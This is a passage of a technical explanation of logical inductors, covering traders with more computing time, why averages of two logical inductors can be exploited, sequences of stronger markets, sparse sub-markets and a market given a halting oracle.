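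Garrabrant and colleagues write this trader's strategy in about n³ log n steps, which exceeds the n² limit. Much of that time goes into repeating long sums of earlier purchases. The strategy can be shortened if each line updates a running total instead and the kth purchase cannot begin before day k². The formula for day n then covers at most √n purchases, with about n lines for each, so a program can write it in about n√n · log n steps. The trader still buys every share eventually, so the theorem also holds for the smaller class.

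## Traders with more computing time

Let M₁ be a logical inductor, and let χₙ be the sentence that is true exactly when M₁ prices it below 0.50 on day n. As n grows, M₁'s price for χₙ on day n approaches 0.50, because no polynomial-time trader can work out in time which side of 0.50 the price will fall on. A trader with more computing time can, so a market that such traders cannot exploit has to price χₙ close to 0 or 1 on the same day. Both markets are logical inductors, but a market that averages their prices is not.

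### Two logical inductors and their average

Let f(n) be the number of steps that M₁'s program takes to compute its prices for days 1 to n. Applying the usual construction to a list of the traders whose programs run in time polynomial in f(n), instead of n, gives another market, M₂. A program can still produce this list, because it can run M₁ through day n, count the steps, and use the count to set each trader's time limit. Since f(n) is at least n, the list includes every polynomial-time trader, so M₂ is also a logical inductor.

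A program with this much time can compute M₁'s price on day n and so determine whether χₙ is true. It can then put each true χₙ in a sequence of theorems and each false one in a sequence of refutable sentences. The proof of Provability Induction also works for the larger class, since its traders have time to write these sentences and keep track of their old bets. M₂'s price for χₙ on day n therefore gets close to 1 when χₙ is true and close to 0 when it is false. This involves no paradox, because χₙ refers to M₁'s price, not M₂'s.

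On two late days, the prices might look like this:

| χₙ is | Price in M₁ | Price in M₂ | Average price | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.4999 | 0.98 | about 0.74 | buy | about $0.26 |
| false | 0.5001 | 0.02 | about 0.26 | sell | about $0.26 |

The average approaches 0.75 on days when χₙ is true and 0.25 on days when it is false. A trader can profit from this by reversing the smoothed trader's orders. It orders 10x − 5 shares at a price x between 0.40 and 0.60, buys one share at higher prices, and sells one at lower prices, while keeping to the usual limit of one share in open bets. The average price may mislead this trader on finitely many early days. After that, it gains at least 20 cents on every share, and its bets keep closing, so it exploits the average market.

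The trader's program runs in polynomial time because it never computes M₁'s price. It only has to write down χₙ and a short formula. The average price then shows whether χₙ is true, because M₂ did the long calculation and averaging preserves its result.

The same trader can't exploit either of the original markets. In M₁, its orders shrink towards zero as the price approaches 0.50, and it loses money on the few shares it trades. In M₂, it buys shares of true sentences for nearly a dollar and sells shares of false ones for almost nothing. M₁'s price gives no usable information about whether χₙ is true. M₂'s price and the average both give this information, but the average is too far from 0 or 1. Eventually, every sentence that the average market prices near 0.75 is true, so the average market violates Recurring Unbiasedness.

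The trader can exploit the mixture for any fixed weights strictly between 0 and 1. If a market gives M₁'s price a weight of w and M₂'s price a weight of 1 − w, its prices approach 1 − w/2 for true sentences and w/2 for false ones. With w = 0.9, they approach 0.55 and 0.45, so the trader needs an order that changes more steeply near a price of 0.50, but it gains about 45 cents a share. With w = 0.02, it gains about one cent a share.

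### How much the criterion leaves open

M₁ and M₂ receive the same proofs on the same days, and both satisfy the criterion. But on day n one may give χₙ a probability of 0.50 and the other 0.98, and disagreements this large keep occurring forever. Their probabilities for any one χₙ eventually converge, because the axioms prove or disprove every χₙ. But by the time M₁'s probability for χ₁₀₀ has settled near 0 or 1, M₁ has already had to give many later liar-like sentences probabilities of about 0.50. The criterion therefore doesn't determine a single rational probability for a sentence on a given day, even in the long run.

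For liar-like sentences, averaging the two markets' prices would be worse than following M₂, and a trader with little computing time could profit from the averaged prices.

The criterion doesn't constrain prices on any finite number of days. If we change all of a logical inductor's prices on the first thousand days to 0.50, the altered market still meets the criterion. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited the altered market. Another could stay out of the original market for a thousand days and then copy the first trader's orders, substituting 0.50 wherever their formulas refer to a price from those days. The two traders' holdings would differ only by the first thousand days of trades, which have a limited value. The copy would therefore exploit the original market, which no efficiently computable trader can do. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite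 perturbations.

For sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, even the limits may differ between logical inductors. Non-Dogmatism requires only that each limit be strictly between 0 and 1, and coherence relates the limits of different sentences without determining them. If two logical inductors have different limits, most mixtures of those limits are not the limits of any logical inductor, because there are uncountably many possible weights but only countably many programs, and so only countably many computable markets. This counting argument doesn't settle the case of rational weights.

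### A sequence of stronger markets

M₂ is computable, so there are also liar-like sentences about M₂'s prices, and M₂'s prices for them approach 0.50. Let f₂(n) be the number of steps that M₂ takes to compute its prices for days 1 to n. A market M₃ that withstands all traders with time polynomial in f₂(n) gets M₂'s liar-like sentences right on their own day, but it prices its own liar-like sentences near 0.50. Repeating the construction gives M₄, M₅ and so on.

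The table gives the price that each market approaches for a liar-like sentence on the day to which the sentence refers.

| Liar-like sentences about | Price in M₁ | Price in M₂ | Price in M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁'s prices | 0.50 | 1 if true, 0 if false | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| M₂'s prices | 0.50, if they look random to its traders | 0.50 | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| M₃'s prices | 0.50, if they look random to its traders | 0.50, if they look random to its traders | 0.50 |

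The condition in the table comes from the theorem Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, which requires the frequency of true sentences to converge. For M₂'s liar-like sentences, Recurring Unbiasedness guarantees only that this frequency keeps returning close to one half.

No two markets in the sequence can be mixed successfully. The weaker market prices the liar-like sentences about its own prices near 0.50, and the stronger one prices them near 0 or 1, so a polynomial-time trader can exploit the average of the two markets just as it exploits the average of M₁ and M₂.

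A single computable market can be stronger than every market in the sequence. Let f₁ = f and g(n) = f₁(n) + f₂(n) + … + fₙ(n). A program can compute g(n) because it can construct each market's program from the one before. Suppose traders get time polynomial in g(n). This class includes every trader that M₂, M₃ or a later market has to withstand, because g(n) is eventually at least as large as that trader's own time scale, and a program can store the trader's strategies for the finitely many earlier days. The resulting market prices all the sequence's liar-like sentences correctly in the long run. But it is computable, so it has liar-like sentences of its own, and the process can start again from there.

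### What additional time improves

A larger class of traders makes market prices reflect more patterns by day n. For example, the claim for day n might be that the digit of π at position 2ⁿ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ on day 50) is a 7. If there is no shortcut for finding such digits, polynomial-time traders can't calculate them on the day, and a logical inductor's price approaches 0.10. Exponential-time traders can calculate the digit, so a market that they can't exploit gives the claim a price close to 0 or 1. For such a market, Provability Induction covers every sequence of theorems that a program can write in exponential time.

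M₂ has the same guarantees about limits as M₁. Prices in M₁ already converge to limits that obey the laws of probability, because the traders used to prove this need very little computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Their proof doesn't use the traders' time limit, so it also applies to the stronger markets M₂ and M₃, and to every other computable logical inductor whose axioms can describe computer programs.

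A stronger market is not necessarily better on every day. In the construction, the limit on a trader's profit doubles with each place down the list. If a longer list moves a trader with a one-dollar budget from number 10 to number 20, its limit rises from $6,144 to about $6.3 million. The market still withstands this trader, but it may take longer to correct the mistake the trader has found.

### The cost in running time

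Every increase in the traders' computing time makes the market slower. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* shows the same pattern for programs that predict a sequence of bits. One predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to the first n bits never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives them. A predictor that runs in about f(n) steps cannot, in general, dominate all predictors with the same time limit.

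A predictor can do far worse than a rival with only slightly more computing time. In a variant of the liar-like sequence, each bit is the one that a predictor L considers less likely. L gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. A rival can run L and predict the less likely bit with certainty, which takes hardly any longer. After 20 bits the rival's probability is more than a million times L's, and the ratio keeps growing, so L's probability eventually falls below any fixed fraction of the rival's.

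For markets that write prices as fractions, M₂'s running time is at least exponential in M₁'s. Traders with time polynomial in f(n) can write formulas with f(n) lines of repeated squaring. By the argument about very steep traders, these formulas force M₂ to use denominators with at least 2 to the power f(n) binary digits on infinitely many days. If M₁ needed only 2ⁿ steps, M₂ would need denominators with 2 to the power 2ⁿ digits on those days. If day 10 were one of them, the denominator would have about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ digits. M₃'s running time is in turn at least exponential in M₂'s.

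We can also get a stronger market without changing the list of traders, by keeping a logical inductor's prices only from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ). *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if these days are renumbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no exponential-time trader exploits the resulting market. The deductive process has to skip the same days.

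1. Suppose an exponential-time trader exploited the sparse market. For some constant c, its program takes at most c · 2^(nᶜ) steps to write its nth strategy.
2. A trader in the full market can run this program on day 2^(2ⁿ) and place the same order, after changing the references to earlier prices to the corresponding days. On all other days it does nothing.
3. This takes only polynomial time, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any power of n. With c = 2 and n = 10, the program needs at most 2¹⁰¹ steps, while the number of the day is 2¹⁰²⁴.
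4. Between its trading days the trader's holdings don't change, and the deductive process can only rule out worlds. Its possible losses therefore remain limited while its possible gains still grow without bound. A polynomial-time trader would exploit the logical inductor, which is impossible.

The argument extends to other pairs of classes, so a market's strength depends partly on how much computation happens between one numbered day and the next. Someone who wants the guarantees of the exponential-time market on day 5 can run an ordinary logical inductor until day 4,294,967,296.

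The converse is false. If we make some price alternate between 0.40 and 0.60 on the skipped days, the sparse market stays the same. But that price never converges in the full market, and a polynomial-time trader can exploit the full market.

### A halting oracle in place of the clock

Any computable market can be exploited by a computable trader that simulates it. Giving the market a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any given program will stop on a given input, removes this problem.

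With the oracle, the list of traders no longer needs clocks and can contain every program, so it includes every computable trader. On day n, the market uses the oracle to check whether program k stops on input n. If it does, the market runs the program, however long it takes, and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. If the program doesn't stop, trader k makes no trade that day.

The rest of the construction works as before. Traders must still use continuous strategies, because the oracle can't supply a suitable price where none exists. No computable trader can exploit the resulting market.

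A market is normally defined as a computable sequence of price lists, but here the definition has to allow prices that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The criterion has to refer to computable traders instead of efficiently computable ones. The deductive process can stay the same, because computable traders can run it themselves. If the process also revealed facts that no program can compute, such as the results of coin tosses, traders would need its output as an input to use those facts.

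With these changes, Provability Induction covers every computable sequence of theorems, however slow the program that generates them. The oracle market therefore comes to price the liar-like sentences of M₁, M₂ and every other computable market correctly, each on its own day.

Arithmetic can express liar-like sentences about the oracle market's own prices, but the axioms may be unable to settle them. If a program stops, a record of its run gives a proof that it stops, but for some programs that never stop, the axioms provide no proof of this. A bet on a liar-like sentence might therefore never close, so the proof of Paradox Resistance no longer applies automatically. Adding the oracle's answers to what the deductive process reveals would settle these sentences, but a trader with the same oracle could simulate the market and exploit it. To withstand that trader, the market would need a stronger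 oracle that could also answer questions about programs that use the first one.

The proof about convergence times also fails for the oracle market. It shows that a calculable timetable would make it possible to decide which sentences are theorems, but a halting oracle can already decide this by determining whether a search for a proof ever stops. The oracle can even produce a timetable for a computable logical inductor. For each day in turn, one asks it whether a search for a later day on which the theorem's price is 1 − ε or less would ever stop. After the first day for which the answer is "no", the price stays above 1 − ε.

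A market with the oracle can use a similar series of questions to find the limit of any sentence's price in M₁ to any accuracy. If it skipped the trading and set its prices to these limits from the first day, a polynomial-time trader would exploit it.

Suppose the language includes sentences c₁, c₂, c₃, … about which the axioms imply nothing, like the results of coin tosses that nobody ever sees. The first m of them have 2ᵐ possible combinations of truth values, and the prices of these combinations add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ.

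The trader goes through the combinations for m = 1, then m = 2, and so on, holding one combination each day. If the price is x, it buys 2ᵐ/max(1, 2ᵐx) shares, which cost at most a dollar in total. The next day it sells them at the same price and moves on to the next combination, so it never risks more than a dollar. With m = 10, it eventually reaches a combination that costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar per share and holds 1,024 shares of it. These are worth $1,024 in a world that the deductive process will never rule out. The possible gains grow without limit as m increases. If the market has to round its final probabilities to rational numbers, it can round more finely each day, which limits the trader's total loss from the small price changes.

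This is a rather weak kind of exploitation. In any one world, the trader's holdings have negative value on most days, with large gains only on the rare days when it holds the combination that is true in that world. These gains still count because the definition requires the plausible values to have no upper bound, but doesn't require the trader ever to keep the money.
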